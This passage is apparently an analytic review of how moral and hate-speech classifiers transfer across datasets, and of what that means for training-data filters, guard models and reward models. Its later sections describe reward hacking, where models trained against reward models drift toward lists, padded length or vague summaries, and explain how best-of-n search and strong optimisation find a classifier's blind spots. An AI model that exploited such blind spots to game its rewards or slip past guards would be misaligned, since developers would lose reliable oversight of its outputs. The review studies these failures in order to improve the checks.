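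Most of the other models in these studies are old. Those that Casanova and colleagues tested date from 2023 to January 2025, and Wang and Song chose cheap models suited to bulk labelling, so the strongest current models may follow definitions considerably better. Newer models have clearly improved on some problems. Melis and colleagues found that Llama-3 misjudged 94% of the HateCheck statements that quote hate speech to condemn it, while MiniMax misjudged 16% in 2026. But the gap for women, which HateCheck first reported for BERT in 2021, remained in three of the four newer models.

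## Whether other moral classifiers fail in the same way

Hate speech classifiers may fail across datasets for reasons specific to hate speech. Law and party politics shape its definition, and the teams that built the early datasets searched for slurs and inflammatory topics. If classifiers for other moral concepts transfer well between datasets, these factors probably explain the failure. Otherwise, the cause could be moral concepts generally, or how people train classifiers.

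The evidence so far suggests that other moral classifiers also do badly when trained on one narrow dataset, and that they improve with more varied data or a larger model. But most of this evidence is about identifying which moral concern a text raises, and much less is about judging whether an act is right or wrong.

### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others have developed since 2004, traces moral judgements to five kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Annotators label each text with the foundations it involves, if any. A story about a politician who spends tax money on his own house gets the fairness label. The labels usually show only that a foundation is relevant, so a tweet defending the police and a tweet attacking them may both be labelled authority. Some datasets split each foundation into a virtue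 and a vice, such as care and harm, which gives ten labels.

Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023), in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*, trained BERT on each of four such datasets and tested it on the others. They compared it with a method that needs no labelled texts and measures how close a text's words are to a list of words for each foundation. The table gives F1 averaged over the ten labels, weighted by how often each occurs.

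| Tested on | BERT, general tweets | BERT, covid tweets | BERT, tweets by US Congress | BERT, news | Word lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tweets | – | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Covid tweets | 0.49 | – | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Tweets by US Congress | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| News | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.16 | – | 0.17 |

BERT beat the word lists in only three of the twelve transfers. Its scores were poor, but there are no scores for BERT trained and tested on the same dataset, so we can't tell how much its performance dropped in transfer.

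Some of the failure comes from how common each label is. Care and harm dominate the covid tweets, so a classifier trained on them gains little in training by predicting the other labels. One version of Guo and colleagues' system, trained on covid tweets, scored zero on six of the ten labels in a sample of 370 congressional tweets. Giving more weight to examples of rare labels raised the average F1 for this transfer from 0.12 to 0.35, mostly because the system flagged more tweets. It caught 97% of the tweets about authority, but only 12% of the tweets it flagged for authority were about authority, compared with 10% of the whole sample. A program that attached all ten labels to every tweet in the sample would score about 0.28, compared with BERT's 0.10.

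Guo and colleagues also tried to remove cues about where a text came from. They trained the system so that a second classifier could not identify the source dataset from the system's internal numbers. Averaged over the twelve transfers, this raised F1 only slightly, from about 0.26 to 0.29, and reweighting the labels then raised it to 0.35. Pooling datasets usually helped too, but adding the news articles to BERT's training data of covid and congressional tweets lowered its score on the general tweets from 0.35 to 0.31.

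#### Better transfer from mixed data

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, got better results from a plain recipe. They pooled 87,135 texts from Twitter, news and Reddit and fine-tuned five copies of RoBERTa, one for each foundation. AUC on held-back texts was between 0.83 and 0.85. They then tested the classifiers, which they call Mformer, on four other datasets with no further training:

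| Dataset | AUC across the five foundations |
|---|---|
| Arguments from debate websites | 0.81 to 0.86 |
| Short stories that psychologists wrote to illustrate each foundation | 0.75 to 0.95 |
| Social Chemistry (everyday rules of thumb) | 0.70 to 0.80 |
| Moral Integrity Corpus (rules of thumb behind chatbot answers) | 0.65 to 0.75 |

Mformer did better on the debate arguments than on held-out news sentences, where its AUC was only 0.71 to 0.75 even though it had trained on news. As a rough comparison, Shubeli and colleagues' BERT averaged 0.731 on a third hate-speech dataset after training on two.

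Wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation for Mformer's low scores on the last two datasets, because another classifier does much better on the same data. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that wrong labels explain the scores, and they may be partly right. For example, Mformer gave a high care score to a rule about tempering honesty with compassion, which the annotators had not marked as care, and this does look like a mistake by the annotators.

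In *MoVa*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) prompted GPT-4o-mini to score all five foundations at once, without training it for the task. Mformer did better on the kinds of text it had trained on, but GPT-4o-mini had the higher AUC for every foundation on both rules-of-thumb datasets and on the psychologists' stories. GPT-4o-mini may have seen some of these public datasets during training, which would inflate its scores.

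Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on 50 or 300 examples from Mformer's training data often made it worse on new datasets. With 30,000 examples, it beat Mformer in 17 of 20 comparisons, but the version without fine-tuning was the best of all in 12 of the 20. So fine-tuning reduced the model's ability to transfer, as it seems to have done when Llama3-8B learned to detect hate speech from a single set of tweets.

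Chen and colleagues used 16 datasets to test moral foundations and three other frameworks: ten human values such as achievement and tradition, seven forms of cooperation, and ten moral rules such as "do not deceive". The pattern mostly held. On one human-values dataset, two fine-tuned models led on familiar material, but the prompted models led on unfamiliar material, with an accuracy of 0.87. In the equivalent test for moral foundations, the best accuracy on unfamiliar material was only 0.60. Prompting a general model therefore helps with transfer but doesn't guarantee it.

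Adding definitions to the prompt made no significant difference for moral foundations, but it helped with four of the seven forms of cooperation, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini's training data contained less about the cooperation framework. This fits the hate-speech results, where models had already learned their own meaning of the term and a definition changed little.

### Moral labels and similar wording

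Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, argue that moral foundation labels are unusually hard to learn because they group situations whose wording has little in common. For example, "Kicking a kid out of his birthday party" and "Not telling my mom I smoke weed" both carry the authority label. Language models learn which words turn up in similar contexts, which doesn't help them connect these two sentences. Liu and colleagues therefore expect a model to label a new situation correctly only if it has trained on a similar one. Moral foundations might still be an easy case for classifiers, since someone who knew nothing about ethics could guess that a text mentioning courts and equal pay involves fairness.

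When BERT was fine-tuned on 7,500 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry and the Moral Integrity Corpus, its accuracy on the training data approached 100% within a few passes, but its accuracy on held-out examples stayed much lower. The gap was small on a standard test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. More training data brought the film-review classifier close to perfect accuracy, but it barely helped on the Moral Integrity Corpus and did not help on Social Chemistry.

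If this is right, the classifier would fail on almost any new dataset, because it needs a close match for every new case. But wrong labels would produce the same results. A network can memorise labels that follow no rule, and it will then score near 100% in training and badly on anything new. Liu and colleagues take the high training accuracy as a sign that the task isn't too difficult, but a network could also reach it by memorising. Nguyen and colleagues had already blamed the labels in these same two datasets for Mformer's low scores.

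Mformer's results also count against the strong version of the claim. Mformer never trained on Social Chemistry but still reached an AUC of 0.70 to 0.80 there, so Social Chemistry's labels and the labels Mformer trained on must share something that a model can detect in the text. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask several careful annotators to relabel a few hundred held-back examples and check whether the errors remain.

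### Delphi and everyday right and wrong

Delphi comes closer to a classifier of right and wrong. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million examples built from crowdworkers' judgements in earlier datasets (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). It labels "helping a friend" as good and "helping a friend spread fake news" as bad. On unseen examples from the same collection, Delphi was right 92.8% of the time, while GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. Delphi was also right on 88.7% of 259 situations that the team made by adding context to simple acts, so it could handle some novelty.

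Neither of those is a cross-dataset test, but the team did test transfer with hate speech. They used three models with 11 billion parameters each: T5, a general language model; Unicorn, T5 with extra training on common-sense questions; and Delphi, Unicorn with the moral training added. They fine-tuned each model on 100 posts from the first round of Dynamically Generated Hate and tested it on all four rounds. The scores are macro-F1.

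| Model | Round 1 (home) | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 86.7 | 62.0 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Unicorn | 86.9 | 67.1 | 59.6 | 59.7 |
| Delphi | 86.3 | 71.1 | 66.3 | 65.1 |

Moral training made no difference on the first round but added 4 to 7 points on the later ones. Some or all of that gain may reflect practice on a similar task rather than a general grasp of wrongdoing. Delphi's training data included about 28,000 examples from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, in which annotators had judged whether posts were offensive. These are under 2% of the data, but the task is very close to detecting hate speech. Training a version without them would show how much of the gain came from the rest.

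Even Delphi lost 15 to 21 points after the first round. One team produced all four rounds under one definition, so conflicting labels are an unlikely cause. The later rounds were deliberately harder, but when Delphi trained on 100 posts from every round, its score on the last three rose from 67.6 to 79.6. Much of the loss therefore came from training on one kind of post, although the version trained on every round also had four times as many examples.

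Delphi also fails the working test for having a concept, which is that irrelevant changes shouldn't alter a verdict. It labels practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30, and performing genocide wrong but okay "if it creates jobs". In a more systematic check, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups. Delphi rejected the statement that a group had a right in 1.3% of cases overall, and in 6.1% for groups defined by wealth or class. Some of these answers may describe the world as it is, since the overall rate fell to 0.2% when the statements were about rights people *should have*.

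#### The objection to averaging

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) object to the whole project of training systems to make moral judgements. (Talat co-created the Waseem and Hovy dataset under the name Waseem.) They argue that, at best, a system like Delphi reproduces the average judgement of the people who labelled its data. Averaging a crowd's guesses works for the weight of an ox, which can be measured, but moral questions have no comparable check, and majorities can be badly wrong. Hostility to Roma people is a majority view in parts of Europe, and a system trained on judgements from there could absorb it. They also think that people form their moral views through argument, and that a system that hands down verdicts shuts off that argument.

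In a revised version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi describes what people think and doesn't tell anyone what to do. They compare it to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions without endorsing them. They also answer the charge that conflicting judgements can't yield a consistent ethics, arguing that moral philosophy normally starts from conflicting intuitions. In the method called reflective equilibrium, people adjust their principles and their judgements of particular cases until the two fit together.

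The comparison with a survey is weak. A survey might show that 60% of people approve of something and 40% don't, while Delphi gives one verdict without showing the split. The point about conflicting intuitions is better, since a theory can begin with inconsistent data. But Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve the conflicts in the way these methods require, and its verdicts on drumming suggest that it hardly resolves them.

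The objection means that 92.8% measures agreement with a particular group of people. Most annotators were white and American in the source datasets that recorded who they were. Talat and colleagues also point out that the labels cover more than morality. Delphi classifies drinking soy milk as bad if you're allergic to soy, which is sound advice but not a moral judgement. A classifier could learn these labels perfectly without learning what "wrong" means.

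### Fairness and the golden rule

Another approach uses no moral labels. In *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts*, Izzidien and Stillwell (2021) define a fair act as one that a person would accept if someone did it to them. To test whether "the man murdered the security officer" describes a fair act, they give ALBERT, a language model related to BERT, the sentence "a man would ... like to be murdered" and ask it to fill the gap. ALBERT fills it with "not", so the act counts as unfair.

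The method uses no labelled acts, so it can't pick up cues from a labelled dataset, but it can still pick up the wrong concept. Izzidien and Stillwell's own counterexample is "The police arrested the hacker". Hackers never wish to be arrested, so the method classifies the arrest as unfair. They propose asking instead whether a hacker would be happy being hacked, and the model outputs "never". But someone has to know beforehand that the arrest was a response to hacking and that the hacking is what should be judged, so a person has already made most of the moral judgment before the model is used.

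The paper reports only single examples like these, with no scores on a test set, so we can't judge transfer from it. An earlier method of Izzidien's, in *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations capable of reflecting meaningful fairness assessments*, rests on the same idea. It places a verb on a scale built from pairs such as gain and loss, or joy and pain, and it reached an F1 of 97.0 on a list of verbs. But the test was easy because most unfair acts are also unpleasant, so a list of verbs can't show whether the method measures unfairness or unpleasantness. Testing it on arrests and deserved punishments could, because they are unpleasant and often fair.

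### Whether there is a pattern to learn

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether moral concepts follow any pattern that can be stated in descriptive (non-moral) terms. Both sides generally accept that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. The cruel acts therefore correspond to some list of descriptive situations, possibly an endless one. The two sides disagree about whether the situations on that list have anything in common besides being cruel.

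In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), John McDowell considers an outsider who doesn't understand the concerns behind a community's moral term. He sees no reason to assume that this person could predict how the community would apply it to a new case. Jonathan Dancy, in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), argues that the moral weight of any feature depends on its context. Pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but pleasure in another person's pain makes the act worse. The effect of a slur also depends on context, since a slur that makes one post hateful is harmless in a post by someone reporting that they were called it.

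Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith reply in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that people learn moral words from a finite number of examples and then apply them to new cases. If the examples had nothing descriptive in common, learners would have nothing to pick up. They conclude that there must be a descriptive pattern, even if nobody can state it. A defender of McDowell can say that learners pick up a moral pattern, such as cruelty itself. But learners still have to recognise cruelty in what they see and hear, which again raises the question of whether cruel acts have something descriptive in common.

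Gilbert Harman's *Moral Particularism and Transduction* (2005) connects the dispute with statistical learning. A learner normally fits a general rule to labelled cases and then applies it to new ones. In transduction, the learner uses the labelled cases together with the specific new cases in question, and labels only those new cases. Harman uses this to argue that someone could reasonably reach a moral verdict without first accepting a general principle, even an unconscious one. He is describing how people may reason, which leaves open whether a pattern exists. Transduction works only if the new cases resemble the labelled ones in some usable way.

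A trained classifier normally works in the first way. Its parameters are fixed and it can label any text, so it amounts to a general rule in descriptive terms, though one far too long to write down. Does its success or failure on new datasets show who is right?

A classifier's failure on a new dataset is very weak evidence about whether the moral concept has a pattern, because reliance on surface cues, conflicting labels and narrow training data can all cause failure whether or not it does. The pattern could also depend on things that aren't in the text, such as who is speaking.

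Success on new data is more informative than failure. No classifier could beat chance on unseen text if the labels followed no pattern in it. Mformer reached an AUC of 0.95 for authority on stories outside its training data, so some descriptive pattern exists for that label, at least in those stories. Dancy can accept this, because he doesn't deny that a feature may usually count the same way. McDowell can add that a language model isn't his outsider, since it was trained on an enormous amount of text in which people praise and blame one another. In *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, Pock, Ye and Moore (2023) similarly argue that a model has already absorbed a society's moral concepts by learning how that society's words relate to one another. They argue from a general theory of meaning, without experiments.

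Cases where context reverses the meaning of a feature would be better evidence than average scores. If models kept failing on these cases however varied their training, while people agreed about them, McDowell and Dancy would have a stronger case. One comparison counts against them, because MiniMax in 2026 made far fewer mistakes than the older Llama-3 had on the HateCheck statements that quote hate speech to condemn it. However, newer models may have been trained on HateCheck, and their training data also contains more human moral argument than any outsider would have read. To imitate McDowell's outsider, researchers would have to pretrain a model on text with the moral language removed, then test whether it could learn the concept from labelled examples alone.

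## What follows for classifiers used to constrain AI systems

Developers of language models use classifiers for hate speech and other harms at three stages. Before training, classifiers filter the text the model will learn from. After this initial training, a reward model scores the model's outputs, and further training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Once the model is in use, a guard model screens users' messages and the model's replies.

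In each of these uses, the classifier has to judge text unlike its training data, so a cross-dataset test is a better guide to how it will perform than a test on held-back posts. But the text differs for different reasons, and mistakes have different consequences. A filter trained on online comments has to judge every kind of web page, and any text it wrongly removes is missing from the language model's training data. A guard has to handle new users, new topics and new content policies. It can wrongly block a harmless answer or let a harmful one through, though people can notice and correct these mistakes. With a reward model, training the language model causes the shift, because it favours outputs that score well, including those that do so by mistake.

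### Filtering training data

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured how filtering text affects a model trained on what remains. They used C4, a large collection of English web pages, and Google's Perspective, which estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. They trained one 1.4-billion-parameter model on all of C4 and three more on the pages that scored below a chosen cut-off. Then they gave each model the beginning of a text, collected 25 continuations, and checked whether Perspective scored any of them above 0.5.

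| Cut-off for training pages | Pages kept | Prompts with a toxic continuation, harmless prompts | Prompts with a toxic continuation, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters agreed that the filtered models wrote less toxic text, but the models also became less capable overall. The model with the strictest filter predicted web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Welbl and colleagues measured this with loss, the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that comes next. Loss rose by 7% on the pages that Perspective rated least toxic. It rose by 34% on the pages rated most toxic, which is partly what a filter is meant to do.

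Loss also rose more on text about minorities and on text by them. The unfiltered model had nearly the same loss on sentences about actresses (3.414) and actors (3.412), but after filtering, loss was higher for actresses. Among ethnic groups, the unfiltered model had the lowest loss on sentences about Hispanic Americans, and filtering raised the loss on those sentences the most. The unfiltered model already had a higher loss on tweets in African American English than on tweets in the English of white Americans (5.53 against 4.77), and filtering widened the difference. Filtering had passed the dialect bias that other researchers had found in classifiers on to a language model.

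After strong filtering, Perspective also became a poor measure of progress. Raters judged most of the continuations that it still scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Names of identity groups were especially common among the false alarms, so a team that kept filtering until high scores disappeared would also lose harmless text about gay people.

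Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, studied methods for detoxifying a language model that has already been trained. One of them, PPLM, trains a toxicity classifier on the model's activations and uses it to shift them away from toxicity as the model generates text. The researchers measured the damage to the model with perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in the English of white Americans and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority identity.

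Stronger steering widened the gap between dialects. With GeDi, which adjusts the model's probabilities using a second, smaller model, perplexity on African American English started at about three times the figure for white Americans' English and rose to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Crowdworkers also preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic only half as often when the prompt was in African American English.

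Xu and colleagues trained the classifiers on news-site comments and tested the models on tweets, so some of the damage comes from the change of source. They attribute the unequal part of the damage to the labels, which associate the dialect and the names of minority groups with toxicity, as the labels in the hate-speech datasets do.

Loss and perplexity can also fail to reveal this kind of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter that accepts at least a share ε of a model's outputs can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n on a text of n tokens. If the filter accepts at least 1% of outputs and the text has 100 tokens, the limit is 0.046. A filter that blocked every mention of actresses could therefore leave the loss almost unchanged. This means a small gap in loss between groups is not evidence of fairness, although a large gap is evidence of bias.

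#### Later audits

The 2021 models were very small by current standards, and few developers would discard 78% of their data to reduce toxicity. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) tested seven filters on samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and counted how many mentions of named people each one removed. The three toxicity classifiers removed between 0.1% and 0.9%. One, a FastText model trained on Jigsaw's comments, removed 0.3% of the mentions of Western men and 0.9% of those of Western women. A filter based on a list of sexual words removed 2.3% of the mentions of Western men and 4.2% of those of Western women.

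Filters for writing quality, which keep pages that resemble Wikipedia or pages popular on Reddit, removed between 11% and 45% of mentions. They removed more mentions of men than of women. Toxicity classifiers at ordinary settings remove a disproportionate but small share of text about women, so the quality filters are the better place to start when checking who disappears from training data. The count covers only people with a Wikidata entry, so it doesn't measure the loss of a dialect or of ordinary people's writing. Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found no mention of a filter for harmful text in the reports on ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.

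In June 2026, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues published a larger audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran four filters and three guard models on sentences from Common Crawl that mention a gender or a region of origin. The table gives the percentage of sentences that the sexual word list and the guards flagged.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
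| Sexual word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

The rates are high because every sentence compared had already set off at least one of the four filters. Most of the sentences also have no human label, so the table can't separate bias from a real difference in content. If pages that mention transgender people are more often pornographic, for instance, an unbiased system would flag more of them. The same doubt applies to the audit's most extreme result, in which Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences about Central Americans and 26.2% of those about people from elsewhere. The sexual word list flagged 99.3% of the sentences about Central Americans, so many of them may come from a few similar adverts.

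To check the verdicts, two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a training set. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guard had flagged. These are not error rates for the web as a whole, since Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The percentages also depend on the question, because the students had to consider the harm of removing a sentence as well as the harm of keeping it. One of them defended an advert for call girls because sex workers might otherwise go unrepresented, but a team enforcing a content policy would probably remove it. It is easier to justify keeping a sentence about how doctors examine warts, which one filter had flagged.

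Some researchers doubt that developers should filter toxic text at all. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models trained on increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Their unsteered outputs became more toxic as the amount increased. But after steering away from toxicity, the same models became less toxic, and probes could detect toxicity more accurately in their activations. Apparently, a model needs an internal representation of toxic text to avoid producing it. Welbl and colleagues had seen the reverse effect with filtering. A toxicity classifier built on their most heavily filtered model's activations had an F1 of 0.73, down from 0.78 without filtering. If this holds for larger models, filtering could weaken the guards and probes that developers later build on the same model.

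### Guard models under new policies

A guard model comes with a taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm it should detect, and these taxonomies differ as much as definitions of hate speech do. Among sentences that had passed every filter in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues, over two thirds of Llama Guard 3's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, while three quarters of MD-Judge's were for toxicity and the representation of groups. Two guard models may therefore disagree only because their makers wanted them to catch different things.

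Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, removed this difference by relabelling 32,460 conversations and other items from nine safety datasets under one taxonomy of 15 harms. Three language models from different companies first labelled every item independently. When all three agreed on whether an item was safe and on which harms it involved, their answer stood. People chose the labels for the other 12,327 items, 38% of the total.

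The result, GuardZoo, allows a cross-dataset test in which conflicting labelling schemes can't be the main cause of failure. Mo and colleagues trained guards on seven of the sources, then tested them on held-back items from those seven and on the other two sources. The category score in the table is the macro-F1 for identifying the right harms in unsafe items.

| Guard after training | Accuracy, home → new sources | F1 on unsafe items, home → new sources | Category score, home → new sources |
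|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 89.2 → 83.1 | 91.4 → 46.4 | 69.9 → 20.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 89.0 → 81.5 | 91.3 → 36.9 | 70.5 → 19.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 88.2 → 84.8 | 90.5 → 66.1 | 68.8 → 28.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 88.6 → 83.9 | 90.9 → 65.6 | 69.7 → 24.5 |

Accuracy hardly falls, which is misleading because unsafe items are much rarer in the new sources, and the same rarity pushes F1 down. Recall doesn't depend on the mix, and the table contains enough information to put limits on it. The share of all items that a guard correctly flags is

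correct flags = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

On the new sources, Qwen3Guard-8B correctly flagged 5.4% of all items as unsafe, and Llama Guard 3 correctly flagged 14.9%. At least 14.9% of the items must be unsafe, so Qwen3Guard-8B caught at most 37% of the unsafe items. On the home test, it correctly flagged 57.5% of all items and misclassified 11.0%. Even if every error was a missed unsafe item, it caught 57.5/68.5 = 84% of the unsafe items. Its recall therefore fell from at least 84% to at most 37%, with the labelling scheme held constant.

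This is good evidence that a large transfer failure can occur without conflicting labels. It doesn't show how much of the failure comes from surface cues, because the new sources may be harder and there are no scores for guards trained on them. Harms that are rare in the new sources may also lower the category score. Still, the four guards scored almost the same on their home data but very differently elsewhere, as had two systems trained on the same hateful tweets, so home scores give a developer little basis for choosing among the guards.

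Without the extra training, guards were much worse at naming harms. On the dataset used for that training, Llama Guard 3's category score rose from 3.9 before training to 68.8 afterwards. Most of the initial shortfall must come from the unfamiliar taxonomy, since the same model learned the task from labelled examples.

#### Policies from companies and regulators

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, extracted over 1,000 rules from more than 150 policies published by platforms, employers, professional bodies and governments. Language models wrote examples that break each rule, then rewrote each example as a harmless text on the same topic. On Instagram's policies, 19 guards averaged an F1 of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation.

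Hate speech is one of the best-covered harms in guard training, so the difference probably reflects what the guards were trained to detect. Newer guards cover more harms. The Llama Guard series' average F1 over 23 Instagram categories rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and its F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech fell from a peak of 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth, so a wider taxonomy evidently doesn't guarantee better performance on harms that were already in it.

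Across the social media policies, the guards' average precision was 0.701 and their average recall 0.479, so they missed about half of the violations. Since half of the test items were harmless, those figures imply that the guards also flagged roughly 20% of harmless items. The harmless items were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so ordinary messages should cause far fewer false alarms. Even if the false alarm rate were a tenth as high, a service where 1% of messages break the rules would get about four false alarms for every correct flag.

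#### Image guards under five policies

The clearest test of whether a guard can apply changing policies uses images. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an image editor to make a safe copy of each unsafe picture, changing as little as possible, such as turning a weapon into a camera. Annotators labelled the 62 pairs under five policies. The most permissive allows everything in the set, and the strictest forbids even a kiss. The guard receives the policy text along with the image.

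| Model | QwenGuard's own benchmark | Another image benchmark | Five policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, general model | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on QwenGuard's data | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 |

QwenGuard was trained to imitate labelled answers under one set of rules. It did very well on its own benchmark but worse than the general model when the policy changed. The version in the last row was trained on the same data but rewarded for each correct verdict, and it kept much more of the general model's flexibility. With so few images and two intentionally strange policies, the exact scores mean little. Still, the pattern matches the results for hate speech and moral foundations, where narrow fine-tuning also damaged a general model's ability to transfer. An operator whose policy changes often may be better off with a general model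 that is given the policy than with a specialised guard.

### When the classifier supplies a reward

A reward model usually learns from pairs of responses to the same request. People say which response they prefer, and training adjusts the reward model so that the preferred one scores higher. In the standard formula, the probability that people prefer response B to response A is

P(B preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(A) − r(B)))

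where r is the score. A lead of 2 points corresponds to a probability of 88%. A harm classifier can also serve as a reward directly, with a higher reward for outputs that it considers harmless.

The simplest way to use a reward is called best-of-n. The language model writes n responses and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a classifier passes 5% of bad outputs and makes its mistakes independently. A single bad output has a 5% chance of passing. Among 50 bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

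1 − 0.95^50 = 0.92

The classifier is as accurate as before, but the system now searches for the classifier's mistakes. A bad output is selected only if it also outscores any good candidates. In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. If a classifier passes nearly every bad output on one topic and none on others, most batches of 50 will contain no mistake, but once training has moved the language model onto that topic, almost every bad output will pass.

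A second classifier helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If each classifier passes 5% of bad outputs and their errors are independent, both pass only 0.25%, and the chance that at least one of 50 bad outputs gets through falls from 92% to 12%. With identical mistakes, it stays at 92%. If both pass the same 1% of bad outputs, the chance is at least 1 − 0.99^50 = 39%, however good they are on the rest.

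#### Reward models that agree at home

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how similar real reward models' mistakes are. They pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds, at each of three sizes, and fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. This gave 25 reward models per size for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully in conversation, and summarising news accurately.

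The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. At the largest size, they predicted people's preferences between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time on the summary and conversation tasks. Their rankings diverged further after reinforcement learning had changed the responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run agreed more and overrated mostly the same outputs.

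Combining five reward models helped, especially when they came from different pretraining runs. In best-of-n on the Reddit task, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above an ordinary one 85.3% of the time when a single reward model chose it. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed and 90% for one that varied the pretraining seed. This fits the hate-speech classifiers whose errors hardly changed with the fine-tuning seed, so a team that wants models with different errors has to vary more than that seed, for example the pretraining seed.

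Ensembles still failed when all their members shared a bias. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, because a vague summary is less likely to contain an error. Researchers call this reward hacking. None of the tasks was moral, but a model could exploit a moral reward that depends on a surface cue in the same way. If a toxicity classifier rates text as more toxic when it contains the word "gay", a model can raise its reward by never mentioning gay people.

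An ordinary evaluation may not catch the problem. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated running robot together with a reward model that learned from comparisons of its movements. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new robot from scratch. The longer the first robot trained between rounds of comparisons, the better it ran and the worse the new robot did. They suspect that the comparisons came to include mostly good running, so the reward model learned little about the clumsy movements a new robot starts with. Judging the reward model by the robot trained alongside it is like testing a classifier on held-back posts from its own dataset.

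#### Why stronger optimisation magnifies errors

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original language model. The penalty has a weight λ, and a smaller λ allows the model to change more. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, use a known formula for the best possible solution. The trained model's probability of giving response y is proportional to

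original probability of y × e^(r(y)/λ)

Suppose the score r is the true reward plus an error N. Then e^(r/λ) equals e^(true reward/λ) × e^(N/λ), so an undeserved bonus of N multiplies a response's probability by e^(N/λ). The true reward lost through a faulty reward model provably depends on this factor, which grows exponentially as N grows or λ shrinks.

Suppose all responses are equally good, but one in 1,000 has a feature that wrongly adds 1 to its score. With λ = 1, the trained model gives such responses 0.27% of the time. This rises to 13% with λ = 0.2 and 96% with λ = 0.1. A test on 1,000 ordinary responses would contain about one example of the fault. An error that adds the same amount to the score of every response to a request does no harm, because it cancels out.

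The same paper explains both why ensembles work and where they fail. As an ensemble of reward models grows, a model trained on its mean score approaches the one that would result from averaging infinitely many training runs. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many members halve it. If that infinite average equals the true reward, a large ensemble is nearly ideal. But if every training run overrates lists, the average does too, and adding members only makes the error more consistent.

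The proofs assume that training finds the exact optimum. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, best-of-n came close to it but three common training methods fell well short, so the formula describes an ideal optimiser better than a typical training run. The researchers also point out that preference comparisons record which response people prefer but not by how much, so a reward model can fit the comparisons perfectly and still score some responses far too high.

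### Matching the remedy to the cause

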